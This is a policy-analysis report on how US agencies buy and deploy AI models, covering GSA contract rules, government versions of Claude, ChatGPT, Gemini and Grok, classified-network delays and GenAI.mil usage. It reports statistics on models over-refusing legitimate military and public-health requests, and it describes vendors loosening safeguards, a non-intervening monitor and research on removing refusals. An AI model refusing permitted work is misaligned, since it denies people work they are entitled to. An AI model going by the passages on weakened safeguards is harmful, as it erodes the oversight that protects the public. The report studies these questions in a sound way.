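GSA also runs USAi, a platform where officials can test several vendors' models before buying one. It was free when it opened in August 2025. Since September 1, 2026, agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* (2026). In return, GSA handles the acquisition work and much of the testing. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free* that this spares agencies long trials, which rapid advances in AI can make pointless.

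The platform gives a cautious buyer some of the tools it needs. Its dashboard reports how well a model performs in particular uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. Agencies can rerun the tests as often as they like to check for drift, a decline in performance over time. GSA had not recommended how often to rerun them, and Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said any general guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the agency's use. He also said in May 2026 that GSA was still working out how to calculate the return on these tools.

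USAi usage figures by model and tier would be direct evidence of what agencies choose. The models share one platform and one approval process, so differences in use would reflect quality and price more than access. GSA passes usage costs on to agencies, so it presumably has the records needed to produce these figures.

The figures that GSA and the vendors have announced are much less specific. GSA says its AI agreements expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, but that figure includes people who have access and don't use the tools. Anthropic says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The administration told agencies to stop using Claude in February, so the starting figure may have been unusually low. Neither GSA nor Anthropic breaks these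 figures down by stronger and weaker models.

Anthropic has also publicized a four-week pilot of Claude with 34 developers in Utah state agencies. Business Today reports that 71% of them said they had saved at least 20 hours. The figure is based on the developers' own estimates, without a comparison to another model, so it doesn't show whether a weaker one would have saved them nearly as much time.

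### What the rules require of a model

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for civilian agencies. Its two April 2025 memoranda cover how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). M-25-22 mainly protects the government as a customer. It tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. In December 2025, OMB added guidance asking for "unbiased" language models, meaning ones that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

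#### Testing and human review

The strictest testing requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Agencies must report on pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal. They had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them.

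Documented compliance is poor. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. When an agency doesn't report a test, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or just didn't report it.

The definition also lets agencies avoid the requirements by keeping a person in charge of the decision. An official who reads an AI summary and then decides can say that the summary was not the principal basis for the decision. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the "principal basis" test as their reason and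 that the definition was "extremely narrow". Brookings also found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label since 2024, including a system that helps FBI field offices triage threats.

This gives agencies much more reason to limit an agent's autonomy than to choose a more reliable model, since an agent that acts alone is harder to keep out of the high-impact category. If a person nominally makes the decision, the agency can skip the testing requirements even when the model is often wrong. That person may come to accept the model's suggestions without checking them.

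#### The GSA contract clause

GSA has written its own contract clause for language models. The first widely circulated draft, in March 2026, required American AI systems and would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order. GSA retreated from that licence in its June draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

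The clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it on September 28 as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and handles government data directly. The clause also overrides the vendor's commercial terms.

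As its title indicates, the clause is mainly about safeguarding data. It covers matters such as ownership, incident reporting and foreign control of suppliers. But a few of its terms concern how the model behaves, as described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*:

- The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
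- The government may run automated tests for truthfulness and safety, and also for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases its bias, or makes it perform less well or less truthfully.

The requirement to report changes comes closest to a demand for predictability. The Pentagon's January memorandum rewards a vendor for supplying new models quickly, whereas this term requires the vendor to tell its customer when a change has made the product worse. The protection is still weak, because being told doesn't give the agency a right to keep the old version, and the vendor will usually be the first to judge whether a change is material. A new version that is better on average but fails on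 different questions might not trigger a report.

None of these four terms requires a person to review the model's work or sets a minimum standard for reliability. In GSA's earlier drafts, the most detailed requirements for the model's answers concerned ideology, and GSA replaced most of them with the "reasonable efforts" wording after industry objected. A vendor with an unusually consistent model could easily meet the final clause, but its less consistent competitors probably could too.

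### What the federal inventory counts

OMB publishes an annual inventory of AI uses, which should show whether agencies run agents or mostly use AI to search, draft and summarize. The latest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive reports 105% growth since 2024 and Brookings reports 69%, because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive uses 1,757, while other accounts give 2,133.

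Part of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that the main reason was more comprehensive reporting, which now included research and development. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it omits most of the government's highest-stakes work.

The published breakdowns don't separate agents from other tools. FedScoop reports that science was the most common category, followed by administration, IT, law enforcement and health. The law-enforcement category, for example, could cover both a search tool and an agent that opens investigations. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) lists the common functions as text analysis, summarizing, document processing, data analytics, prediction and chatbots. Agents aren't on that list, which suggests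 they were a small part of civilian use in 2025, but the list has no counts.

Everyday drafting and summarizing is probably much more common than it appears in the inventory. One entry can represent a tool with five users or 50,000, and some agencies reported their ordinary commercial products in a separate inventory. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. He was pleased that agencies were getting "cutting-edge technology", because slow purchasing and security reviews had often left them with outdated products.

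These agencies seem to show their caution by moving slowly. Nearly 60% of the uses with a recorded stage in the inventory were still in a pilot or had not reached deployment. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and describes a risk-averse culture in which even talented staff may fall back on "safer, more conventional approaches" if they doubt that their leaders will support experiments. Some of those officials might welcome a more predictable model, but it wouldn't help any who are waiting for money, trained staff or a manager's approval.

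## How government versions differ from commercial models

All four of the Pentagon's prototype suppliers offer their models to government under special names or terms. For a government version, the vendor may have changed the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to give it new knowledge or skills. It may have reduced refusals through more training or different standing instructions. It may have loosened the filters, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Or it may have changed only where the model runs or what the license permits.

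A cautious buyer needs to know whether the vendor changed the hosting, the weights or the filters. If only the hosting differs, as seems true of the GPT-4 service that Microsoft put on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies in 2024, tests of the commercial model mostly apply to the government version too. If the weights differ, the buyer has a new model and needs new tests. If the filters differ, the government version may allow a request that the commercial product blocks, even though the model is identical.

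### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon had been using it since March 2025 through Anthropic's partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), which struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said it could work in top-secret environments.

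Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four improvements:

- The models refuse less when they work with classified information.
- They understand documents and information from intelligence and defense better.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They are better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

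The announcement claims greater capability with documents, languages and cybersecurity data, but gives no test scores. The claim about classified information is about how willing the model is to work with it. It may be sensible for a commercial model to decline to discuss a document marked "secret", because the document might be leaked. On a classified network such documents are routine, so a model that behaved the same way would wrongly treat much of its users' material as leaked.

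#### Whether Anthropic trained it differently

Anthropic probably changed the weights. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the models as "custom-built", and it is hard to improve a model's command of a dialect without further training. In July 2025, Anthropic also said it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" under its Pentagon agreement, which would change the weights again.

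The announcement doesn't describe the training method, which could have been supervised fine-tuning, RL or both. So we can't tell whether Claude Gov had more or less RL than the commercial Claude of the time.

An agency that wants fewer refusals from a model like the current Claude mostly has to ask the developer for a different version, because it would struggle to make the change itself. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that simple tricks for getting round a model's rules worked on older models but are much less effective on current versions of Claude. Özden cites independent researchers who put Claude Sonnet 4.6 through long automated conversations designed to make it violate its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The model violated it 2% of the time.

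#### The same safety testing, but different safeguards

Anthropic says that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Two models can go through the same tests and score differently, so this statement doesn't show that Claude Gov's results matched those of the other models. Anthropic could also accept a result for cleared analysts that it wouldn't accept for the public.

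The protections around the model also differ. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The model's training is the only technical barrier Anthropic provides against dangerous requests to Claude Gov, although the platform around the model may have others.

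#### The usage-policy exceptions

Anthropic began loosening its terms for some agencies before it announced Claude Gov. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated March 16, gives the same example and says that all other restrictions remain, including those on weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". When deciding whether to make an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's legal authority, how much independent oversight the agency has, and how well the model suits the proposed use.

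The help page also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a level on Anthropic's scale of how much protection a model requires. Anthropic assigns higher levels to models with more dangerous capabilities. An agency that wanted the looser terms might therefore have had to use a less capable model, a trade-off that no other rule described here imposes.

The Pentagon's terms seem to have allowed more than the help page does. The court found that, as of January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. This may be because Anthropic doesn't count lawful military hacking as "malicious", or because it negotiated the Pentagon's terms separately. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions that Anthropic later refused to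 drop. But these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

#### A model that stays the same

Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a Pentagon system, it can't access, alter or shut it down. The model doesn't change with use, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to improve it. Before a replacement is used operationally, cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence in the lawsuit, which the government did not rebut.

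This arrangement offers much of what a cautious buyer might want. Analysts use the same model every day and know that the next one will be tested before they receive it. Testing doesn't guarantee that the new model will succeed wherever the old one did, but it gives the Pentagon a chance to find failures beforehand. The Pentagon got this stability without choosing a weaker model, and its model refused requests less often than the commercial one.

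Not every agency that uses Claude has Claude Gov. Anthropic also has a similarly named product, Claude for Government. The court describes the August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration as one to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. But two months earlier, Anthropic had said that only users in classified environments could have it. A civilian agency that bought Claude for $1 therefore may not have received Claude Gov.

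### ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT for the military

OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov early in 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* calls it a "specialized version" of the chatbot and names the Space Force and the Air Force Research Lab as its first customers. A vendor could specialize a chatbot by retraining the model or by running it on servers the government accepts, so the description is not evidence that ChatGPT Gov was trained differently.

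The military version arrived on GenAI.mil in August 2026. Vincent calls the models there "government-tuned" but doesn't explain how they were tuned. In technical use, tuning a model usually means training it further, but people also use the word loosely for changes to its settings. Albergotti reported in February that OpenAI was offering the Pentagon the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual guardrails, which suggests the looser meaning, although OpenAI could have changed the product in the six months after that report. For now, there is better evidence that OpenAI changed the hosting than that it changed the training.

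OpenAI has agreed to supply models for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will run them in the cloud and keep full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around a model. This includes updating the classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests or answers. OpenAI also says that it will not put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, and that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work".

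OpenAI published this statement the day after it signed the agreement, while it was publicly defending the deal. Outsiders can't check the statement against the contract's section on oversight because that section is redacted.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, its classified service is more closely guarded than Claude Gov, but it isn't necessarily more predictable. OpenAI can update a classifier as soon as it discovers a new kind of misuse, which Anthropic can't do for Claude Gov. But each update may also cause the service to refuse legitimate requests it used to answer. Buyers who care about consistency would want advance notice of changes to the filters as well as to the model.

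### Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

Albergotti reported that Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon. This is the best evidence that their military versions differ from the commercial ones in more than hosting. It doesn't prove that the models were trained differently, because a vendor can make a model more permissive by changing its standing instructions.

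OpenAI made a similar claim in its statement about the Pentagon agreement, saying that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI didn't name the labs, and it was comparing itself favourably with competitors. But the California court's later description of Claude Gov fits the claim quite well, since Claude Gov has a monitor that can't intervene and limits that exist only in the contract.

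Albergotti's report was about the Pentagon, so it doesn't show that Google and xAI also loosened the versions they sell to civilian agencies. Gemini for Government could behave just like commercial Gemini while the Pentagon's Gemini refuses fewer requests, and the same goes for Grok. An agency would have to compare the exact model versions, standing instructions and filters to know whether another agency's experience applies to its own product.

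### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The contract text that Biddle published is the most explicit request for a permissive model. The document, labelled "P00003", is an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines mission models as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing or what rate counts as minimal.

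OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to this wording. By its account, the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That denial is narrower, because a contract that is no longer active could have contained the phrase.

There are some reasons to doubt that the document was only a draft:

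- Biddle's freedom-of-information request covered only final, executed contracts, and none of the documents that the government released has a draft marking.
- OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text was the signed version.

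None of this settles the matter. The document signed on February 6 is separate from the disputed text, so OpenAI could have agreed to a P00003 without the phrase. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. Some days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would share the correct one, but gave no definite date. As of late November 2026, no news outlet had reported that the government had produced it, though the government could have done so without press coverage.

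The final P00003 would show what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the text is good evidence that somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but weak evidence that the Pentagon got one.

OpenAI's public statement of February 28 is also consistent with a more permissive version. The company said it was not giving the Pentagon "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models", but a safety-trained model can still rarely refuse requests on military subjects. For example, OpenAI could train a model to explain how an enemy unit makes its explosives but refuse to help track an American citizen. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the contract phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", which would contradict OpenAI's statement. The text is too short to show which meaning the Pentagon intended.

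The February 27 amendment, which both sides accept as final, has the same heading about refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The government redacted everything under it. OpenAI and the Pentagon therefore seem to have kept some plan for special models, but the public can't see how the contract now defines them.

### Whether customization mostly makes models more permissive

The table compares the government versions on the properties that buyers and vendors can set separately. It leaves out training because the amount of reinforcement learning is unknown for all of them.

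| Version | Capability | Autonomy | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic claims gains in defense documents, languages and cyber data | Depends on the partner's platform | Higher than commercial Claude |
| ChatGPT Gov | No evidence of a deliberate reduction | Depends on the agency's set-up | Unknown |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Commercial frontier models | Limited for at least some users | Reportedly the same as commercial ChatGPT |
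| OpenAI models on classified networks | No evidence of a deliberate reduction | Contract limits on high-stakes decisions | Disputed; OpenAI says that it kept its safeguards |
| Gemini and Grok for the Pentagon | Commercial frontier models | Limited on GenAI.mil for at least some users | Reportedly higher than the commercial versions |
| Gemini and Grok for civilian agencies | No evidence of a deliberate reduction | Depends on the agency's set-up | Unknown |

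Most vendors known or reported to have changed a model's behaviour for government made it more permissive. Anthropic did so with Claude Gov, and Google and xAI reportedly did so for the Pentagon. OpenAI is the exception, if its own account is right. None of the four is known to have deliberately made a government version less capable or to have reduced its reinforcement learning. The existing restrictions limit autonomy and come mostly from the platform or the contract.

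This is still thin evidence about what buyers prefer. Anthropic built Claude Gov in response to customer feedback, so the lower refusal rate probably reflects something customers asked for. But they may also have asked for more consistent answers, or for an agent that checks with its user more often, and a short product announcement might not list every request.

Making a model more permissive can also make it less capable. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, tried to reduce refusals in a small model they had already trained for military work. The model at first answered 3% of a set of sensitive military questions. When they altered it to answer 69.5%, its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. When they altered it to answer about 93%, performance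 fell by 14%.

These losses come from one method of altering a finished model, and FitzGerald and colleagues think a developer could avoid them by leaving the relevant safety examples out of the later stages of training. Anthropic, Google and xAI control those stages for their own models, so their government versions may have avoided these losses. But a buyer can't assume a more permissive version is otherwise identical, and would need to test it on ordinary work too.

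The same experiment also suggests that adding military knowledge and reducing refusals are separate changes. Before the researchers tried to reduce refusals, their military model answered 3% of the questions, the same share as the general-purpose model they built it from. If this holds for larger models, Anthropic couldn't have made Claude Gov refuse less just by teaching it about defense documents.

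### When a refusal is a mistake

Refusing a lawful task is an error, so a more permissive model can also be more dependable. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered such errors with Claude in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the CDC was using a general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. A public-health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model that also serves the public can't easily distinguish the agency's staff from other users. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly raised the incident in the supply-chain case, although it didn't involve Claude Gov.

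FitzGerald and colleagues measured how common such refusals can be. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and often ask, choosing ones that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models. They separated refusals from deflections, in which a model gives only a vague answer or changes the subject, and from blank replies, which they attributed to filters. The results for some models from the Pentagon's suppliers were as follows:

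| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

These refusal rates are much higher than a soldier would see in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused. EdgeRunner also benefits commercially if general-purpose models look unsuitable for the military, and it keeps these questions private. All the models in the table are commercial versions, and their developers have since released newer ones. The results therefore don't show how often Claude Gov or the Pentagon's Grok refuses.

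The results show that a model that refuses less is not necessarily more predictable. GPT-5.2 refused almost everything, which made it predictable but useless for this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly half the questions, which made it more useful, but a soldier could not count on getting an answer. Deflections may be worse than either, because someone in a hurry may not notice that a fluent reply has left out what they needed.

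Grok 4.1 Fast answered more than three times as many questions with its reasoning mode off as with it on. A user who turned the mode on to get more careful work would have gone from usually getting answers to usually getting refusals. A version that rarely refused in either mode would be more predictable for that user, as well as more permissive.

Fewer refusals are an improvement only if the requests are legitimate. The EdgeRunner test contains only legitimate requests, so a model that answered every question, lawful or not, would get a perfect score. Real users may also misread an order or give an agent the wrong list of targets, and a refusal might prompt them to check.

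A low refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of dependability. A buyer would want to know how often the model completes legitimate tasks and how often it declines tasks that a competent officer would decline. FitzGerald and colleagues want models never to refuse legitimate military questions, but they also say that military models should keep the safety behaviours that don't interfere with a mission. The contract text that OpenAI says it rejected would have measured only how rarely the model refused.

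## What secure networks let users run

An agency's staff can use a government version only if it is available on the network where they work. The Pentagon has several networks, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the rest. GenAI.mil is on the unclassified network, while secret work happens on the SIPR network and top-secret work on JWICS. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that James Mazol, deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, promised to put frontier models on both classified networks.

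A user on a secure network may have a year-old model with no internet access because nothing else was available, rather than because they prefer a conservative product. So it matters how models reach these networks and which features they lose in the process.

### How a model reaches a secure network

The process has roughly five steps:

1. The vendor finds a cloud that the government accepts for data of that sensitivity. Oracle, for example, operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, covering levels from IL2 to top secret, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. The team also has to find enough computing power, keep track of users' security conditions and compile the data the model will use.
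2. Security specialists assess the system. For GenAI.mil, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A former defense official who took part in such tests calls the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).
3. An official reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant an authorization to operate.
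4. The vendor or cloud provider transfers the weights. On an isolated network nobody can download them from the vendor's servers, so a copy has to cross by an approved route.
5. When a new version comes out, the team transfers the new weights and repeats at least some of the testing.

A model can be installed before it is approved for use. When Bloomberg reported on Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 in May 2024, the model was already running, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

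### Where the time goes

Authorization is often the slowest step. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, estimates in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that it routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The model parity rule allows only 30 days for the whole process.

Part of the delay comes from repeated work. Each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's conclusions. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a model to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. The Army can also repeat its own work, because approval on its office network doesn't cover equipment in the field.

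Amazon's government cloud gives a rough idea of how long approval can take once a model is installed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed GPT-5.4 as available in its GovCloud regions in the second half of May 2026. The Defense Department approved it at IL5 on June 25, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Approval came 25 to 40 days after the listing, so this step alone could have used up the whole 30-day allowance.

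ChatGPT took much longer to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9, and work on the military version began that month. In June, Mohammed Husain, an OpenAI manager, forecast a launch in "early July", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), but ChatGPT didn't launch there until August 31. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the delay, but a defense official told Nextgov that engineers had to build an environment separate from the commercial service.

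Google, by contrast, serves government customers from the same commercial cloud as everyone else, with software separating their data, and that cloud already had IL5 authorization when GenAI.mil launched. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, claims in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that this lets the company accredit its software faster than competitors. She was promoting her own product, but Google's spring update did take much less time than adding ChatGPT. The comparison somewhat favors Google, though, because it was updating a product that the Pentagon had already approved.

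The Pentagon is also trying to shorten the paperwork. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described using generative AI for compliance documents that people now type out by hand, and the department is piloting agents for this (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Such agents could save weeks of writing, but the NSA would still have to search for weaknesses, and somebody would have to check that the documents were accurate.

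### How far behind the models are

The table gives the lag for six deployments. Where neither the vendor nor the Pentagon named the model's version, the lag runs from the plan's announcement instead of the model's release.

| Model and destination | Public release | Available to government users | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's isolated cloud | March 2023 | May 2024, before accreditation | About 420 |
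| OpenAI reasoning model on the Venado computer | December 2024, if o1 | Plan announced January 2025 | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 56 |
| GPT-5.4 on AWS GovCloud | March 2026 | Approved at IL5 June 25, 2026 | About 110 |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Version not named | August 31, 2026 | 203 from announcement |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Version not named | August 31, 2026 | At least 212 from announcement |

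In January 2025, OpenAI said it would install o1 or another model from the same series on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Researchers at three national laboratories would use the model. OpenAI announced this plan less than two months after o1's full public release but didn't give a date for when the researchers could start. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's 30-day rule doesn't apply to them.

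The plan shows that a nuclear laboratory was willing to use a reasoning model, a type trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), for sensitive scientific work. But the announcement didn't mention a comparison with a model that had received less RL, so it isn't evidence that the laboratory preferred one kind of training.

The apparent fall in the lag, from 14 months for GPT-4 to eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, could reflect an easier destination as much as any improvement in the process. GPT-4 went to an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies, while Gemini went to an unclassified portal that was already running. Measuring progress on classified networks would require the dates when particular versions reached them, and the Pentagon's announcements of its classified agreements didn't include any.

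#### Whether the Pentagon has met the 30-day target

No deployment in the table demonstrably met the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, but Google's own figure of eight weeks is almost twice the limit. Dahut presented the delay as an achievement, telling Nextgov that military users were "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers".

Some GenAI.mil users had Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks before the full release. If the preview started at least four weeks before that release, those users had the model within about a month of the public. The memorandum calls for the latest models "to be deployed" within 30 days, and it's unclear whether a preview counts as deployment.

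Delays can leave the government a version behind. By early June, Amazon's commercial customers could use GPT-5.5, while federal users of GovCloud had its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which the Defense Department hadn't yet approved for IL5 data.

ChatGPT Mil faced the same problem three days after its launch, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The Pentagon would have had to make Astra available by early October to meet the target. The Department of War's launch release describes ChatGPT Mil's features but doesn't name the underlying model, so outsiders can't tell from it how old the model was at launch.

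### What a model loses on the way

An equally capable model can do less for its users on a secure network, because much of an agent's value comes from its connections to other systems.

The most obvious loss on an isolated network is live internet access, so a model there depends on its training and on whatever documents the agency supplies. GenAI.mil isn't isolated in this way. It offers web searches, a "deep research" function and file uploads, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). But its Gemini model was set up to check answers against cached Google results, which are stored copies of pages. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members worried relying on these results by default would make answers less trustworthy.

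Programming interfaces (APIs) matter most for agents, because without one a person has to copy text between the model and other software. GenAI.mil had no API in September, according to the official who spoke to Vincent. But the Pentagon's separate War Data Platform, which holds logistics, personnel and other data, has an "API-first" design, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026).

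Data rules also limit what users can do. Navy guidance forbids users from putting personally identifiable information or protected health information into GenAI.mil (Military Times, 2026). A personnel clerk therefore can't use it for much of their daily work, however good the model is. The rules guard against leaks, so they would still be needed if the model were more predictable.

Some functions arrive later. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular jobs. The Pentagon said more features would follow. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists more features for Grok for Government, including several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks".

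### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as its first product. Emil Michael promised that "every single one" of 3 million employees, warfighters and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to Mazol, when the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly models the department had built itself.

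The number of users grew quickly. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million by late April 2026, and Michael put it at 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By the start of July it was 1.7 million. Mazol repeated that last figure on September 22, but within two days Graham (2026) reported that another senior official had given a figure of more than 2 million users in one week. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date, unless the two officials were counting different things.

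Most of these people seem to use it only occasionally. Mazol estimated that about half a million were "power users" who worked with generative AI nearly every day. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described all 1.5 million users in June as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate. By May, the Pentagon had counted 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 per person over more than five months. Someone who used a chatbot every day would pass 44 within a few weeks.

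Some of the growth may also have come from sailors who were ordered to switch from other tools, rather than from enthusiasm. In January the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its commands to move to it by April 30. Still, Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth "organic" and said that the department doesn't prescribe how employees use the tools.

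Some users have achieved a lot with drafting alone. Nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times. The department told Congress that this traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The department is promoting the platform, and its claim doesn't compare the quality of the orders. Still, the example suggests that a capable model can be useful even when it can't act on other systems.

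Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that use. The usage figures are therefore evidence about office work, not about which model a commander would trust in an operation.

### What an "agent" on GenAI.mil can do

In May 2026 the Pentagon claimed that its staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents on GenAI.mil. Four months later, an official with access to the platform said, "I can't build agents." Knowing what the platform's agents are makes the two statements easier to reconcile.

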